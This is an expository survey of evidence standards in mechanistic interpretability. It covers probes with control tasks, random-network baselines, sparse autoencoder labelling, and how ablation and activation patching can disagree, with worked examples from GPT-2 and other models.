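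Even the causal use has a looser and a stricter version. In the looser version, a researcher has to explain only part of how the model turns an input into an output. Saphra and Wiegreffe give the example of a model that continues "ABABA" with "B". The usual explanation involves *induction heads*, with some attention heads searching for an earlier "A" and others attending to the token after it. In the stricter version, which they say has not been widely adopted, a mechanism is a complete pathway from input to output. The researcher would also have to explain how the model recognises the repeating pattern and how attending to the earlier "B" leads it to predict "B".

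Kästner and Crook, in *Explaining AI Through Mechanistic Interpretability*, want researchers to find a network's functional organisation, meaning the organised activities of the components that matter for its behaviour. These components belong to the structure the network has learned, which need not follow the layers and modules that engineers designed. Their main example comes from Chris Olah and colleagues, who found a circuit for detecting curves in InceptionV1, an image classifier. The circuit spans five layers and involves about 50,000 parameters. Olah and colleagues traced its connections back to the input and found that simple edge filters feed into detectors for short lines, which feed into detectors for curves.

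Olah and colleagues then used artificial images to test a rival explanation, that the units recognised a limited set of curved objects. The units responded to curves whatever the colour or fill. Finally, the researchers built a curve detector by setting the weights of a blank network by hand. It responded to the same images in much the same way as the original. Of the evidence Kästner and Crook describe, this comes closest to Bechtel and Abrahamsen's full procedure, because it includes recomposition. The hand-built detector shows that the proposed design is enough to detect curves. The claim that InceptionV1 uses the same design depends on the connections the researchers found in its weights.

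Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, define mechanistic interpretability by the kind of explanation researchers look for. Such an explanation must concern the network itself and not the surrounding software, refer to things that exist in the network, give a continuous causal chain, and be open to refutation. It is behaviourally faithful if it produces the same outputs as the model, and *explanatorily faithful* to the extent that the intermediate values it predicts at each layer match the model's activations. Repeated addition and a stored multiplication table, for example, give the same products through different steps. A complete list of the weights would reproduce every activation but explain almost nothing, so Ayonrinde and Jaburi also expect an explanation to compress what the network does into something people can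 understand.

Barez and colleagues use "mechanism" for the organisation of activations, features or transformations that produces a behaviour, and "circuit" for a description of it. The distinction matters because only the description can be wrong. A "circuit for refusals" is a hypothesis about the mechanism that produces refusals, and a different circuit may describe the same mechanism in more or less detail.

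Rabiza considers whether a neural network can be a mechanism. A strict mechanist requires an explanation with no gaps, but the mathematical description of a network leaves out the chips that run it. Rabiza replies that such a description can still be a *mechanism sketch*, which deliberately omits some structural details, and that even a purely mathematical computer can have parts with functions. This seems right for most interpretability claims, since a model normally gives much the same answers on different hardware. Gaps in the description of the computation matter more, such as not knowing how a circuit gets its inputs.

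### Neurons, heads or directions

Researchers also disagree about which parts to look for. Mueller and colleagues point out that neurons and attention heads have a practical advantage because they already exist as separate items in the computation, so a researcher can list them and test them one by one. There are infinitely many directions, and finding the useful ones takes an extra tool, such as a classifier or a sparse autoencoder (a second network that rewrites activations as a sum of a few features from a large dictionary). Using such a tool also requires assumptions. Ayonrinde and Jaburi note that anyone who uses a sparse autoencoder assumes that features correspond to directions and that few of them are active at once.

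Barez and colleagues explain that the mathematics of a transformer gives neurons a special status in some places but not in others. Inside many MLPs, a function called ReLU replaces every negative number with zero, so the pair (3, −1) becomes (3, 0). If we first rotate the pair by 90 degrees, we get (1, 3), which ReLU leaves unchanged, and rotating it back gives (3, −1). The choice of axes therefore changes the result, and the network's own axes are its neurons. The residual stream has no such operation. Ignoring the rescaling step, engineers could rotate the whole stream and adjust the surrounding weights without changing the model's outputs. The architecture therefore gives no reason to treat a single position in the residual stream as a natural part.

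Features raise a further problem because their number depends on the researcher's settings. A team at the AI company Anthropic decomposed a layer of 512 neurons into more than 4,000 features, including ones for DNA sequences, legal language and Hebrew text. A larger dictionary of features splits coarse features into finer ones. (Features can also vary between training runs.) Many researchers see this splitting as a sign that they haven't yet found the network's true features. In *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025) question whether one true decomposition exists. Biologists study organs, cells and molecules without insisting that only one is real, and they choose among them based on what they want to explain or control.

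Their argument works well when one decomposition is finer than another, but it doesn't make all decompositions equally good. Suppose one researcher divides a layer into features for "legal language" and "formal tone", and another divides the same activations differently. If the two schemes predict different results when someone suppresses the legal feature, an experiment can show that one is wrong.

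Some disagreements about features are only verbal. Williams and colleagues point out that people use "feature" both for something inside the network, such as a direction, and for something the network represents, such as the Golden Gate Bridge. Philosophers call these the *vehicle* and the *content*. Two researchers who agree that a model represents the bridge may disagree about which direction does so, and testing this requires interventions on the rival directions. They may also agree about the direction but disagree about whether it stands for the bridge or for San Francisco landmarks in general, and testing that requires new inputs, such as pictures of other landmarks.

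### Weights or algorithm

Disputes about level often use a scheme from the neuroscientist David Marr, who separated three questions about any system that processes information: what it computes and why, what steps and representations it uses, and what physical process carries out those steps. Ayonrinde and Jaburi place matrix multiplication at the third level and say that researchers already know nearly everything about a network there. Researchers still lack an account of the steps, which is the middle level, where explanatory faithfulness belongs.

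Many different algorithms can produce the same outputs, so a researcher who studies only a network's behaviour may describe an algorithm the network doesn't use. Listing the weights avoids this error, but nobody can learn much from a list of 50,000 numbers. The account of the curve circuit is persuasive because Olah and colleagues derived a short description of the algorithm from the weights. The theory of causal abstraction offers a formal way to check whether such a description matches the network.

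It may not always be possible to build an explanation of a network up from its weights. Ayonrinde and Jaburi compare this with physics, where it is not generally known whether the laws of thermodynamics follow from those of particle physics. They also stress that researchers can interpret a network only to some degree of precision, and that the right degree depends on the purpose. A rough account may be enough to steer a model, while a guarantee about a safety-critical system needs a much finer one. In either case, the account can still be wrong at the chosen level of detail.

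### Does training produce separable parts?

Researchers who decompose a network assume that it has parts with distinct roles. Training does not guarantee this, because it rewards correct outputs however the network produces them. Hochstein contrasts communication between nerve cells, where swapping an ion channel for a neurotransmitter would stop the process, with a flowing liquid, where swapping molecules makes no difference. For some behaviours, a network might resemble the liquid, with thousands of components each contributing a little and none having a distinct role.

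The philosopher Michael Silberstein argues that brains already make it difficult to define a mechanism. In his view, much of what a brain does depends on the layout of whole networks, which are partly insensitive to the details of their chemistry and wiring. Many explanations in neuroscience are therefore not mechanistic if a mechanism must have localised parts. Without that requirement, almost any causal explanation counts as mechanistic and the term becomes uninformative. Saphra and Wiegreffe report a similar criticism that studying neurons one at a time may not explain the model, because the concepts they respond to can combine non-linearly.

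Ayonrinde and Jaburi treat the optimistic view as a conjecture. Their Principle of Explanatory Optimism holds that people can understand the algorithms of networks that generalise to unseen examples. They argue that such networks must have learned regularities in their training data, and regularities allow shorter descriptions. Networks trained on random data may memorise it but have nothing to generalise from. However, a short description need not divide into parts that people recognise. Ayonrinde and Jaburi also accept that models sometimes memorise answers or rely on a collection of faulty rules of thumb.

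Kästner and Crook are optimistic because biologists have made sense of many unfamiliar systems, often by inventing new concepts, and network researchers have better access to their subject than biologists ever had. The curve circuit shows that training can produce separable parts. But it comes from the early layers of an image classifier, whose architecture engineers designed to build complex shapes out of simple ones, and researchers may learn little from it about how refusal works in a language model. Barez and colleagues say the field's core assumptions about features are unproven, with evidence on both sides. Researchers therefore have to show that there are separable parts for each behaviour they study.

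### Four candidates compared

The table applies the accounts to four things that researchers might call a mechanism. The last column covers what matched interlevel experiments can show about each candidate's parts, because Craver and his co-authors designed the test for parts, not whole mechanisms.

| Candidate | Organised entities and activities (Machamer, Darden and Craver) | Parts with functions (Bechtel and Abrahamsen) | Causal chain from input to output | Matched interlevel experiments |
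|---|---|---|---|---|
| One direction that changes refusals | No: a possible entity, with no account of what acts on it or what it acts on | No: at most one part with a proposed function | No: one link | Can show that the direction belongs to the mechanism, if the edits stay within its normal range |
| A set of heads, such as induction heads | Partly: the heads have known activities, but their organisation may be unclear | Partly: each head has a function, but other functions have no known part | No: the start and end are missing | Can confirm individual heads, but may miss those with backups |
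| A circuit with its connections | Yes, if it includes what each part does as well as the arrows | Yes, if there is evidence for each part's function | Only if it runs all the way from input to output | Can confirm its parts, but cannot show that the list is complete |
| A full algorithm tied to the weights | Yes | Yes, and researchers can try to rebuild it | Yes | Can test the activations at each step, but not the weights, which no input changes |

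## Evidence from recorded activity

Detection is the only one of the four conditions in Craver, Glennan and Povich's test that a researcher can check without changing the network. To check it, the researcher records a part's activations as the input changes. Researchers usually start with recording because it takes few resources. However, it provides evidence only of association, the lowest rung of Pearl's ladder, and even that evidence can mislead, because researchers have found similar associations in untrained networks.

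### How a probe works

Suppose a researcher wants to know whether a layer distinguishes nouns from verbs. She runs sentences through the network in which linguists have already tagged every word, and records the layer's activations h at each word. She then trains a probe to predict the tag from h. The simplest kind, a linear probe, computes one score per tag,

scores = A h + b,

and picks the tag with the highest score. Training adjusts A and b and leaves the network alone. Finally, she measures the probe's accuracy on new sentences. A more flexible probe is a small neural network with a hidden layer of its own.

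A probe's accuracy depends on the probe as well as on the activations. Hewitt and Liang (2019) point out in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* that if the activations preserve everything about the input, a flexible enough probe with enough examples can learn any task from them. The probe may then be working out the grammatical labels itself instead of reading them from the activations.

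Low probe accuracy is also ambiguous, because the information may be present in a form that the probe can't read. If two units have the same sign on favourable reviews and opposite signs on hostile ones, their signs together determine the sentiment, but no linear probe can classify every review correctly.

### Control tasks

Hewitt and Liang also trained their probes on a control task unrelated to grammar. They randomly assigned each word in the vocabulary one of 45 tags and used that tag wherever the word appeared, so "dog" might always count as an adverb. A probe can succeed at this task only by recognising each word and memorising its tag. They defined a probe's *selectivity* as its accuracy on the real tags minus its accuracy on the random ones.

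They tried this on the first layer of ELMo, a language model from 2018:

| Probe | Real tags (%) | Random tags (%) | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer of 1,000 units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer of 10 units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

The three probes are almost equally accurate on the real tags, but the second could have achieved most of its accuracy by memorising words. On a harder task, finding the word that each word depends on grammatically, a probe with one hidden layer was slightly more accurate on the random version (93.0%) than on the real one (92.3%).

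Selectivity does not measure how much of a probe's score comes from memorisation, since a probe that could have memorised the tags may still have used grammatical information. It also controls for only one kind of shortcut, memorisation. Barez and colleagues take high selectivity to show that the activations genuinely encode the property. This goes too far, because a probe might still rely on something else that varies with the real labels, such as a word's position in the sentence.

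The control score also depends on the activations. A probe can memorise a tag for "dog" only if the activations reveal that the word is "dog". Linear probes on ELMo's second layer were slightly less accurate than probes on the first (96.6% against 97.2%) but more selective (31.4 against 26.0). Hewitt and Liang suggest that this is because a word's identity is easier to recover from the first layer. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) questions the assumption that success on random labels comes from the probe alone. Its own probe, which works by prompting the language model, scored 74.48% on random tags and so looked unselective, although the paper's other tests suggested otherwise.

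Researchers can design a control to test for a specific shortcut. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trains probes to predict whether a patch taken from a given point in a model's written reasoning will succeed. Patches from earlier points succeed more often, so a probe could do well from position alone. The control shuffles the real labels among states at the same position, so position predicts the labels as well as before but nothing else about the states does. All 50 probes in the main analysis beat their controls, by an average of 0.284 for a Llama model and 0.263 for a Qwen model, on a scale where guessing scores 0.5 and perfect ranking scores 1.

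### Readable but unused

No control on the labels can show that the network uses what the probe finds. Take a layer with two activations, h = (s, t), where s tracks a review's sentiment and t its topic, and suppose that everything downstream depends only on

0 × s + 1 × t.

A probe with weights (1, 0) recovers the sentiment perfectly, yet setting s to any other value does not change the output. The same can happen in a large network, because later modules may respond to only some directions in the residual stream. Training does not necessarily remove information in the other directions, since it does no harm if it has no effect on the output. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* describes a patching experiment in which one part of the edited direction correlated with the concept but had no connection to the output.

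Some of this unused information comes from the *embeddings*, the lists of numbers that a language model stores for each token and takes as input. Embeddings already reflect a good deal about meaning and grammar. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier work showing that probes can extract properties that the activations inherit from the embeddings, even when the network does not use those properties for its task.

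A probe can also succeed because of a common cause. Joshi and colleagues describe a layer whose activations predict refusal because an earlier layer encodes another concept that affects both the activations and the refusal. For example, if the earlier layer detects mentions of weapons, it might raise the activations that the researcher probes and make the model refuse by another route.

### The dead salmon and the random BERT

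The title of Méloux and colleagues' paper refers to a 2009 experiment in which neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations and ostensibly asked it to judge their emotions. A standard analysis of the time found spots in the salmon's brain that predicted the emotional content of the photographs. The researchers had tested many spots without correcting for the number of tests, so some passed by chance.

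Méloux and colleagues replaced all the weights in BERT, a language model from Google, with random numbers. They then ran 300 sentences from IMDb film reviews through it and averaged each sentence's activations over its tokens. Several principal components, the directions along which the activations vary most, correlated with whether the review was positive (p < 0.05). A simple probe also predicted the sentiment of sentences outside its training set better than chance.

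Unlike the dead salmon, which took in nothing from the photographs, the random BERT did process the sentences. Random weights scramble the words but don't necessarily erase the differences between them, so "dreadful" and "superb" can still produce different activations. Some of the correlations may be flukes, but the probe's success on new sentences probably reflects real information. That success doesn't show that the network had learned anything about sentiment.

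Méloux and colleagues propose running the same analysis on a set of random networks and calculating

p = (1 + number of random networks that score at least as high as the trained one) / (B + 1),

where B is the number of random networks. They used 20 in each of three trials:

- **Sentiment in BERT (1,000 sentences).** Every layer of the trained model beat guessing by a wide margin, but none differed significantly from the random networks. The gap did widen in later layers.
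- **Parts of speech in BERT (500 sentences).** Only the middle layers passed.
- **Latitude and longitude of places in Pythia-160M, a small language model.** Here the random networks kept the trained embeddings. By the final layers, the trained model scored about 25 standard deviations above them.

The sentiment result is weaker evidence than it looks because it relies on only 20 random networks. With that many, the lowest possible p is 1/21, or about 0.048. If even one random network matches the trained model, p rises to 0.095, above the usual 5% threshold. The simplest correction for testing all 12 of BERT's layers would require p below about 0.004, and therefore at least 239 random networks.

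Failing the test also doesn't rule out that a trained network uses sentiment, because the network may well use information that random weights would have preserved. The comparison measures whether training made sentiment easier to decode, not whether later layers use it.

Méloux and colleagues themselves call beating random networks "a very low bar". They want researchers to specify which causal questions an explanation should answer, what kinds of explanation are allowed and how to measure error, and then to treat the explanation as a statistical estimate with a margin of uncertainty. If several explanations do equally well, the question is not identifiable, and the uncertainty should reflect that. For a probe, the question is how a label depends on the recorded activations, the allowed explanations are simple classifiers, and the error is the rate of wrong predictions. Even with a perfect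 answer to that question, researchers would not know what happens when somebody changes the activations.

### How features get their labels

Researchers use a probe to look for a chosen property in the activations, but a sparse autoencoder gives them features whose meaning they have to work out. One layer can have tens of thousands of features, so language models usually write the descriptions. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) follows a procedure in which GPT-4o-mini reads up to 15 of the passages that activate a feature most strongly and writes a short description. A second copy of the model then gets the description and 100 passages, half of which activate the feature, and predicts which ones do. The description's score is the share of passages classified correctly, so random guessing scores 0.5 on average.

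*Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* treats a feature's label as a hypothesis. The evidence for a label is weak if it rests only on hand-picked activating examples, better if the label predicts the feature's activity on unseen text, and stronger if the label also rules out similar text that doesn't fit it. A label such as "legal language" should be tested on formal business letters, because almost any description can distinguish contracts from unrelated text. Even a label that passes these tests only predicts when the feature is active and, as Joshi and colleagues point out, does not confirm that the feature has any causal role.

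### Labels for features of random networks

In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained sparse autoencoders on several versions of the Pythia language models, with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters.

| Version | What is random | What survives |
|---|---|---|
| Trained | Nothing | Everything |
| Re-randomised except embeddings | All the other weights | The trained embeddings and the typical size of the weights |
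| Fully re-randomised | All weights | The typical size of the weights |
| Untrained | All weights, as they were before training | The architecture |
| Noise control | Each token's embedding, drawn afresh every time the token appears | The other trained weights, but no stable link between a word and its embedding |

They trained each autoencoder on 100 million tokens of text, sampled 100 of its features, and had a 70-billion-parameter Llama model write and test the labels. Label scores for the three kinds of random network were close to those for the trained network, and only the noise control's scores were clearly different. The pattern held across model sizes and, in smaller checks, with different dictionary sizes and with a billion training tokens.

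Some of the labels were poor. One feature of a fully re-randomised network had top examples containing "Starkville", "Stark Raving Solutions" and "Tony Stark", but its automatic label described nouns for people or entities with authority over something.

One possible reason for the high scores is that random weights preserve structure in the text. Suppose the input x is a sum of a few features out of many, x = Dz, where the columns of D are the feature directions and most entries of z are zero. Multiplying by a random matrix W gives

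Wx = (WD)z.

The directions have changed, but z is the same, so an autoencoder can still find a sparse description. Real networks also have non-linear steps, and in toy experiments Heap and colleagues found signs that random networks may even make their inputs look sparser. They leave open which effect matters more.

Heap and colleagues did find that trained and random networks differ in token entropy, which measures how widely a feature's activity spreads over different tokens. A feature that responds to a single token has an entropy of zero, and one that responds equally to eight has an entropy of three bits. In random networks, features mostly responded to one token or a few, at every depth. In trained networks, entropy rose in later layers, and some features responded to many different tokens and still had accurate labels. An average label score hides this difference because a feature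 that responds to only one token, such as "Fest", is also very easy to describe. They therefore claim only that a high average score is not enough to show that sparse autoencoders have found learned computations, not that the autoencoders fail on trained models.

### Randomising the autoencoder

Korznikov and colleagues kept the trained language model and randomised part of the autoencoder. An autoencoder has an encoder, which computes how active each feature is, and a decoder, which contains the features' directions. In one baseline, the directions start out random and can move only slightly during training, keeping a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with their starting points. This baseline's labels scored 0.88 on average, compared with 0.90 for a normal autoencoder's.

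This baseline is less random than it sounds because it leaves plenty of room for learning. A direction that keeps a cosine of 0.8 with its starting point can still reach a cosine of 0.6 with a useful direction at right angles to that starting point. Two random directions in the 2,304-dimensional layer the researchers studied typically have a cosine of around 0.02. The stricter baselines gave mixed results. With the directions frozen, the best single feature for a concept predicted it with an accuracy of 0.70, the same as in a normal autoencoder, though in another comparison the reconstruction explained only 58% of the variance in the activations instead of 85%. With the encoder frozen, only about 30% of the features had labels scoring above 0.7, so label scores can detect some kinds of randomness. The equal accuracy for single concepts is less surprising, since the researchers chose the best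 of 73,728 features and a few will match almost any concept by chance.

A second experiment used artificial data built from 3,200 known features, about 20 of them active at a time. Four types of autoencoder each explained about 71% of the variance. Three recovered only 7–9% of the true features, and the fourth recovered 43%, nearly all of them among the most common. When every feature was equally common, the fourth type recovered 99.9%. A researcher working on a real model has no list of true features to check against, and she can't determine from a good reconstruction how many of them the autoencoder has recovered. Korznikov and colleagues describe their results as a criticism of how people evaluate sparse autoencoders, "not a verdict" on the method.

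### Choosing and excluding candidates

Recordings are still the practical way to choose what to test. A researcher would need nearly 74 million runs to ablate each of 73,728 features separately on 1,000 prompts, but she can record all the features on those prompts in 1,000 runs. She can then pick the 50 features that best separate harmful requests from harmless ones and intervene only on those, using new prompts.

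Recordings can also rule out some candidates. If a component has exactly the same activation whether a request is harmful or harmless, it cannot be passing on the difference. It may still be necessary for refusals, so the recording does not rule out a causal effect. A failed probe is weaker evidence that information is absent, because the information may be there in a form the probe can't use. An inactive sparse-autoencoder feature is also weak evidence, because a more specialised feature sometimes activates in its place.

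If a candidate component survives, the recordings supply the task-to-part half of the mechanism test by showing that the component responds when the task changes. They also show the range of values the component takes in ordinary use, which the researcher needs for the matching condition when she intervenes.

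## Evidence from removing and replacing activity

After using recordings to narrow down the candidate components, a researcher can test each one by removing its contribution (ablation) or replacing it with the contribution the component makes on another input (activation patching). The two methods can lead to opposite conclusions about the same component, although researchers often treat their results as measuring the same thing.

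### Ablation and patching

Let Y(x) be the network's score on an input x, such as how strongly it favours the correct answer, and let a be the activation under test. Ablation sets a to a replacement value r, and its effect is

Y(x | do(a = r)) − Y(x).

In zero ablation, r is zero. In mean ablation, r is the component's average activation over a reference set of inputs. In resample ablation, r is the component's activation on another input, and the researcher usually averages the effect over many such inputs.

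If a head outputs 11 when the answer is "Mary" and 9 when it is "John", mean ablation sets the output to 10 and removes only the information about which name is right. Zero ablation also removes the constant 10, which later parts of the network may rely on. Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) suspected in *Interpretability in the Wild* that this was why zero ablation gave them noisy results. In mean and resample ablation, anything constant across the reference set survives, so the choice of set determines what the ablation removes.

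Activation patching uses a pair of inputs: a clean one, c, on which the network gives the answer of interest, and a corrupted one, k, which is similar but lacks the information needed for that answer. The researcher can copy the clean activation into the corrupted run and see how much of the behaviour returns:

restoring effect = Y(k | do(a = a(c))) − Y(k)

Or she can copy the corrupted activation into the clean run and see how much of the behaviour disappears:

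disrupting effect = Y(c | do(a = a(k))) − Y(c)

Dividing either effect by the gap Y(c) − Y(k) expresses it as a share of that gap. If the score is 4 on the clean input and −4 on the corrupted one, a restoring patch that raises the score from −4 to 0 closes half the gap. A disrupting patch is the same operation as resample ablation, except that its source is chosen carefully rather than at random.

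### A circuit for choosing between two names

GPT-2 small is a language model from 2019 with 12 layers of 12 attention heads each. Wang and colleagues studied how it completes a prompt like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The correct next word is "Mary", the indirect object. The model can find it by listing the names in the prompt, discarding any that appear twice and writing the one that remains.

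They generated sentences from 15 templates with random names, places and objects, and measured the *logit difference* between the right name and the wrong one. A logit is the raw number a model gives each possible next token before converting the numbers to probabilities. The difference averaged 3.56, which makes the right name about 35 times as probable as the wrong one, and the model preferred the right name in 99.3% of sentences. For ablation, they replaced a head's activation with its average over sentences with three unrelated names, which kept the information that a name was due but not which one.

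To find the circuit, they worked backwards from the output with *path patching*, a narrower form of activation patching that changes a head's output only along the direct routes to chosen later components. They first looked for heads that affect the output directly, then for heads that affect those heads, and so on. The result was a circuit of 26 heads in seven classes:

| Class | Role in the example |
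|---|---|
| Duplicate token heads | At the second "John", attend to the first and signal where it was |
| Previous token heads | Copy information about the first "John" to the token after it |
| Induction heads | Use that copied information to signal the same repetition |
| S-inhibition heads | Carry the signal to the end of the sentence and turn the name movers' attention away from "John" |
| Name mover heads | Attend to "Mary" and copy it to the output |
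| Negative name mover heads | Attend to names and make them less likely |
| Backup name mover heads | Copy the name if the name movers stop working |

Other experiments tested what each class does. When Wang and colleagues simulated a name mover attending fully to a name, the name was among the five most likely outputs in over 95% of cases, compared with under 20% for an average head. They also tested which of two kinds of information the duplicate token and induction heads carry. They first replaced these heads' outputs with outputs from sentences in which the position signal was altered. This lowered the logit difference by at least 88% as much as patching the S-inhibition heads did. Outputs from sentences with a different repeated name in the same position had less than 8% of that effect. These heads therefore pass on mainly where the repeated name was, not which name it was. This is good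 evidence for an information claim, because the researchers applied both patches in the same place and in the same way, but the patches carried different information.

If the model finds the answer by discarding repeated names, as Wang and colleagues propose, repeating the correct answer, "Mary", should cause errors. They added sentences such as "Mary had a good day", and the model ranked the wrong name above the right one in 23.4% of cases, up from 0.7%. When the added sentences repeated "John" instead, the rate was 0.4%, so the extra sentence alone did not cause the errors. They acknowledge that someone could have thought of this test without knowing the circuit. The result supports the algorithm more than the particular heads.

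### Faithful, complete and minimal

Identifying important heads one at a time does not show that they form the whole circuit. Wang and colleagues therefore proposed three tests. Let F(M) be the average logit difference of the full model M, and F(C) the average when everything outside the circuit C is ablated. Let C∖K be the circuit without a set of heads K.

A circuit C is *faithful* if its performance, F(C), is close to that of the full model, F(M). The gap was 0.46, so the circuit's 26 heads kept 87% of the model's performance. However, the researchers ablated only attention heads and left every MLP running. The model could not do the task with all the MLPs after the first layer ablated. The result therefore shows only that the 26 heads are nearly enough when the MLPs are available.

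A circuit is *complete* if it includes everything the model uses for the task. To test this, the researchers removed the same heads from the circuit and from the full model and compared the results:

incompleteness = |F(C∖K) − F(M∖K)|

A large value means the model contains something useful that the circuit lacks. The researchers could not try every set K, since even 26 heads have about 67 million subsets. Random sets and whole classes of heads gave small values. The circuit failed the hardest version of the test, in which a search designed to find the worst sets reached 3.09, or 87% of the model's original logit difference.

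A circuit is *minimal* if it contains nothing irrelevant. For each head, the researchers looked for a set of other heads to remove first so that removing the head itself would then change the score. Every head's removal changed the score by at least 1% of the original difference. This test is lenient because a head can pass even if removing it matters only after other heads have been removed.

These tests have to be used together. A smaller circuit, without the backup and negative name movers, came within 0.1 of the full model's score, closer than the 26-head circuit did, so it looked better on faithfulness alone. Random removals quickly showed that it was incomplete, because the full model still had backup heads that could compensate and the smaller circuit did not.

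### How the score depends on the ablation

Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, compared seven earlier circuit studies and found that no two used the same method. They then retested the indirect-object circuit with different methods.

Researchers can ablate either nodes or edges. Ablating a node changes a head's output for every later component, while ablating an edge changes it for only one. Wang and colleagues described their circuit as a set of connections but tested it by ablating nodes. When Miller and colleagues ablated edges at the token positions the circuit specifies, the median score rose from the original 87% to well over 100%. A score over 100% means that the excluded connections, taken together, normally weaken the model's preference for the right name. Miller and colleagues find this worrying because edge ablation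 matches the original hypothesis best.

Other changes also affected the score. Resample ablation gave lower scores than mean ablation, though the difference was statistically significant only for nodes. Ablating at every token position lowered the score, while averaging over more reference sentences raised it. Miller and colleagues also got substantially higher scores when they averaged the percentages for each prompt instead of calculating one percentage from the totals. Suppose the full model's logit differences on two prompts are 8 and 1, and the circuit's are 6 and 2. The circuit recovers 8/9 of the total, or 89%, but the average of the two separate percentages, 75% and 200%, is about 138%.

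They also found that the circuit matched the model on average but not on many individual prompts, so a good average may hide errors that cancel out. A few prompts had scores in the tens of thousands of percent, which can happen when the model's own logit difference is close to zero.

The choice of ablation can change whether a connection seems necessary, as a tiny transformer built from a known program shows. The program computes what share of the characters so far are "x". One connection in the network carries the positions of the characters, which are the same for every input. Resample ablation replaces these positions with identical ones, so the connection seems unnecessary, but zero ablation destroys them, which makes it seem essential. Three automatic methods for finding circuits had appeared to miss part of the correct circuit. All three recovered it perfectly once Miller and colleagues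 defined the correct circuit with the same kind of ablation as the methods used.

Zero ablation and mean ablation both give right answers, but for different tasks. In the name example, zero ablation can reveal the parts that determine that a name should come next, while mean ablation preserves that information and reveals the parts that select which name. A faithfulness score means little unless the researcher also reports the ablation method and what she averaged over.

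### When either of two heads is enough

Redundancy can make patching and ablation disagree even when the researcher makes all these choices sensibly. Let a and b each be 1 if a head is supplying the answer and 0 if it is not, and count the behaviour as successful when the score is positive. Compare a network in which either head is enough with one that needs both:

| Heads supplying the answer | Either is enough: 3a + 3b − 2 | Both are needed: 3a + 3b − 4 |
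|---|---|---|
| Both | 4 (success) | 2 (success) |
| One | 1 (success) | −1 (failure) |
| Neither | −2 (failure) | −4 (failure) |

In the network where either head is enough, restoring one head to a failed run raises the score from −2 to 1, so each head is sufficient. Ablating one head in a successful run lowers the score from 4 to 1, but the run still succeeds, so neither head is necessary. In the network that needs both heads, each is necessary because ablating one causes failure, but neither is sufficient because restoring one to a failed run does not make it succeed. A researcher who patches in only one direction will miss both heads in one of these networks.

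Philosophers call an outcome *overdetermined* when it has two causes that are each enough to produce it. A head can contribute to a behaviour that survives without it, just as each of a person's two kidneys does. The researcher can detect the redundancy by ablating both heads, which lowers the score to −2. Testing combinations soon takes many experiments, since 50 candidates form 1,225 pairs and 19,600 triples. She can also look at the score itself instead of just success or failure, because removing either head lowers it by 3.

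### When the network repairs itself

The score is less helpful when a backup head becomes active only after the main head fails. Suppose the main head's activity is a and the backup's is b = 1 − a, so the backup is off while the main head works. The score 3a + 3b − 2 is then 1 both before and after the main head is ablated. To see what the main head was doing, the researcher has to ablate it while holding the backup at its original value of 0, which lowers the score to −2.

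Wang and colleagues found a case like this in GPT-2 small. When they ablated all the name mover heads at once, the logit difference fell by only 5% because other heads began copying the name instead. The researchers suspected that this backup behavior came from *dropout*, a training technique that switches off random parts of a network and so encourages redundancy.

McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, found similar compensation in a language model with 7 billion parameters whose developers had not used dropout. Dropout is therefore not required for self-repair, although it could still have contributed in GPT-2. They gave the model 1,209 prompts that test factual knowledge, such as which sport Honus Wagner played, and measured two effects of replacing a layer's output. In the notation used above,

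total effect = Y(x | do(a = r)) − Y(x)

direct effect = Y(x | do(a = r), later parts held at their original values) − Y(x)

In the example with the backup, the total effect is 0 and the direct effect is −3. McGrath and colleagues found that, in most layers and on most prompts, ablation did less damage than the direct effect alone, although one would expect it to do more because it can also disrupt later layers. Later layers reacted to the ablation, and when a middle layer was ablated, they restored about 70% of the reduction in the answer's logit. If removing a layer directly lowered the logit by 10, the final reduction would be about 3.

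Backups accounted for only part of this recovery. An attention layer after the ablated one often contributed more, but some late MLPs also changed. These MLPs normally lower the logit of the most likely answer, and they lowered it less when the ablated layer no longer promoted that answer. The output can therefore recover even if no other component takes over the missing layer's function. McGrath and colleagues studied whole layers, so they did not identify which heads were responsible. They also do not know why networks compensate for damage that never occurs in ordinary use. They conjecture that training may occasionally break components and so favour networks that still work without them.

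They also ask which is responsible for the output, the component that normally acts or the ones that compensate, and suggest that the computer scientist Joseph Halpern's theory of actual causality might help. In one version of the theory, something is a cause if changing it would alter the outcome while certain other variables keep their actual values. With the backup held at 0, the main head is a cause of the success and the backup is not. When both heads are working and either is enough, changing one makes no difference while the other is held at 1, so only the two together count as the cause. This seems right for a claim about the unmodified network. The backup name movers belong in an account of what GPT-2 would do after damage, but a successful ablation study of the damaged model does not show that the undamaged model depends on them in ordinary sentences.

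### Patching and ablation measure different quantities

Patching and ablation can disagree even when nothing compensates. Khemais (2026), in *A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations*, proves this for a simplified network in which each component adds its own contribution to the score. Let component i contribute βᵢαᵢ(x), where αᵢ(x) is its activity on input x and βᵢ is a fixed weight. Patching it from input A into a run on input B changes the score by

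βᵢ[αᵢ(A) − αᵢ(B)],

while removing it from the run on B changes the score by

−βᵢαᵢ(B).

Patching measures how much a component's contribution differs between two inputs, while ablation measures how large that contribution is on one of them. Either measurement can be large when the other is small.

In Khemais's example, a network has two components, each with a weight of 1 and an activity of 1 on input A and −0.5 on input B. The sign of the total score, which is 2 on A and −1 on B, determines the network's answer. Patching either component's activity from A into B raises the score on B to 0.5 and flips the answer. Removing either component on B raises the score only to −0.5, so the answer stays the same. A researcher who used patching could report that each component is decisive, while one who used removal could report that each is dispensable, even though both worked on the same input and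 neither component reacted to the loss of the other.

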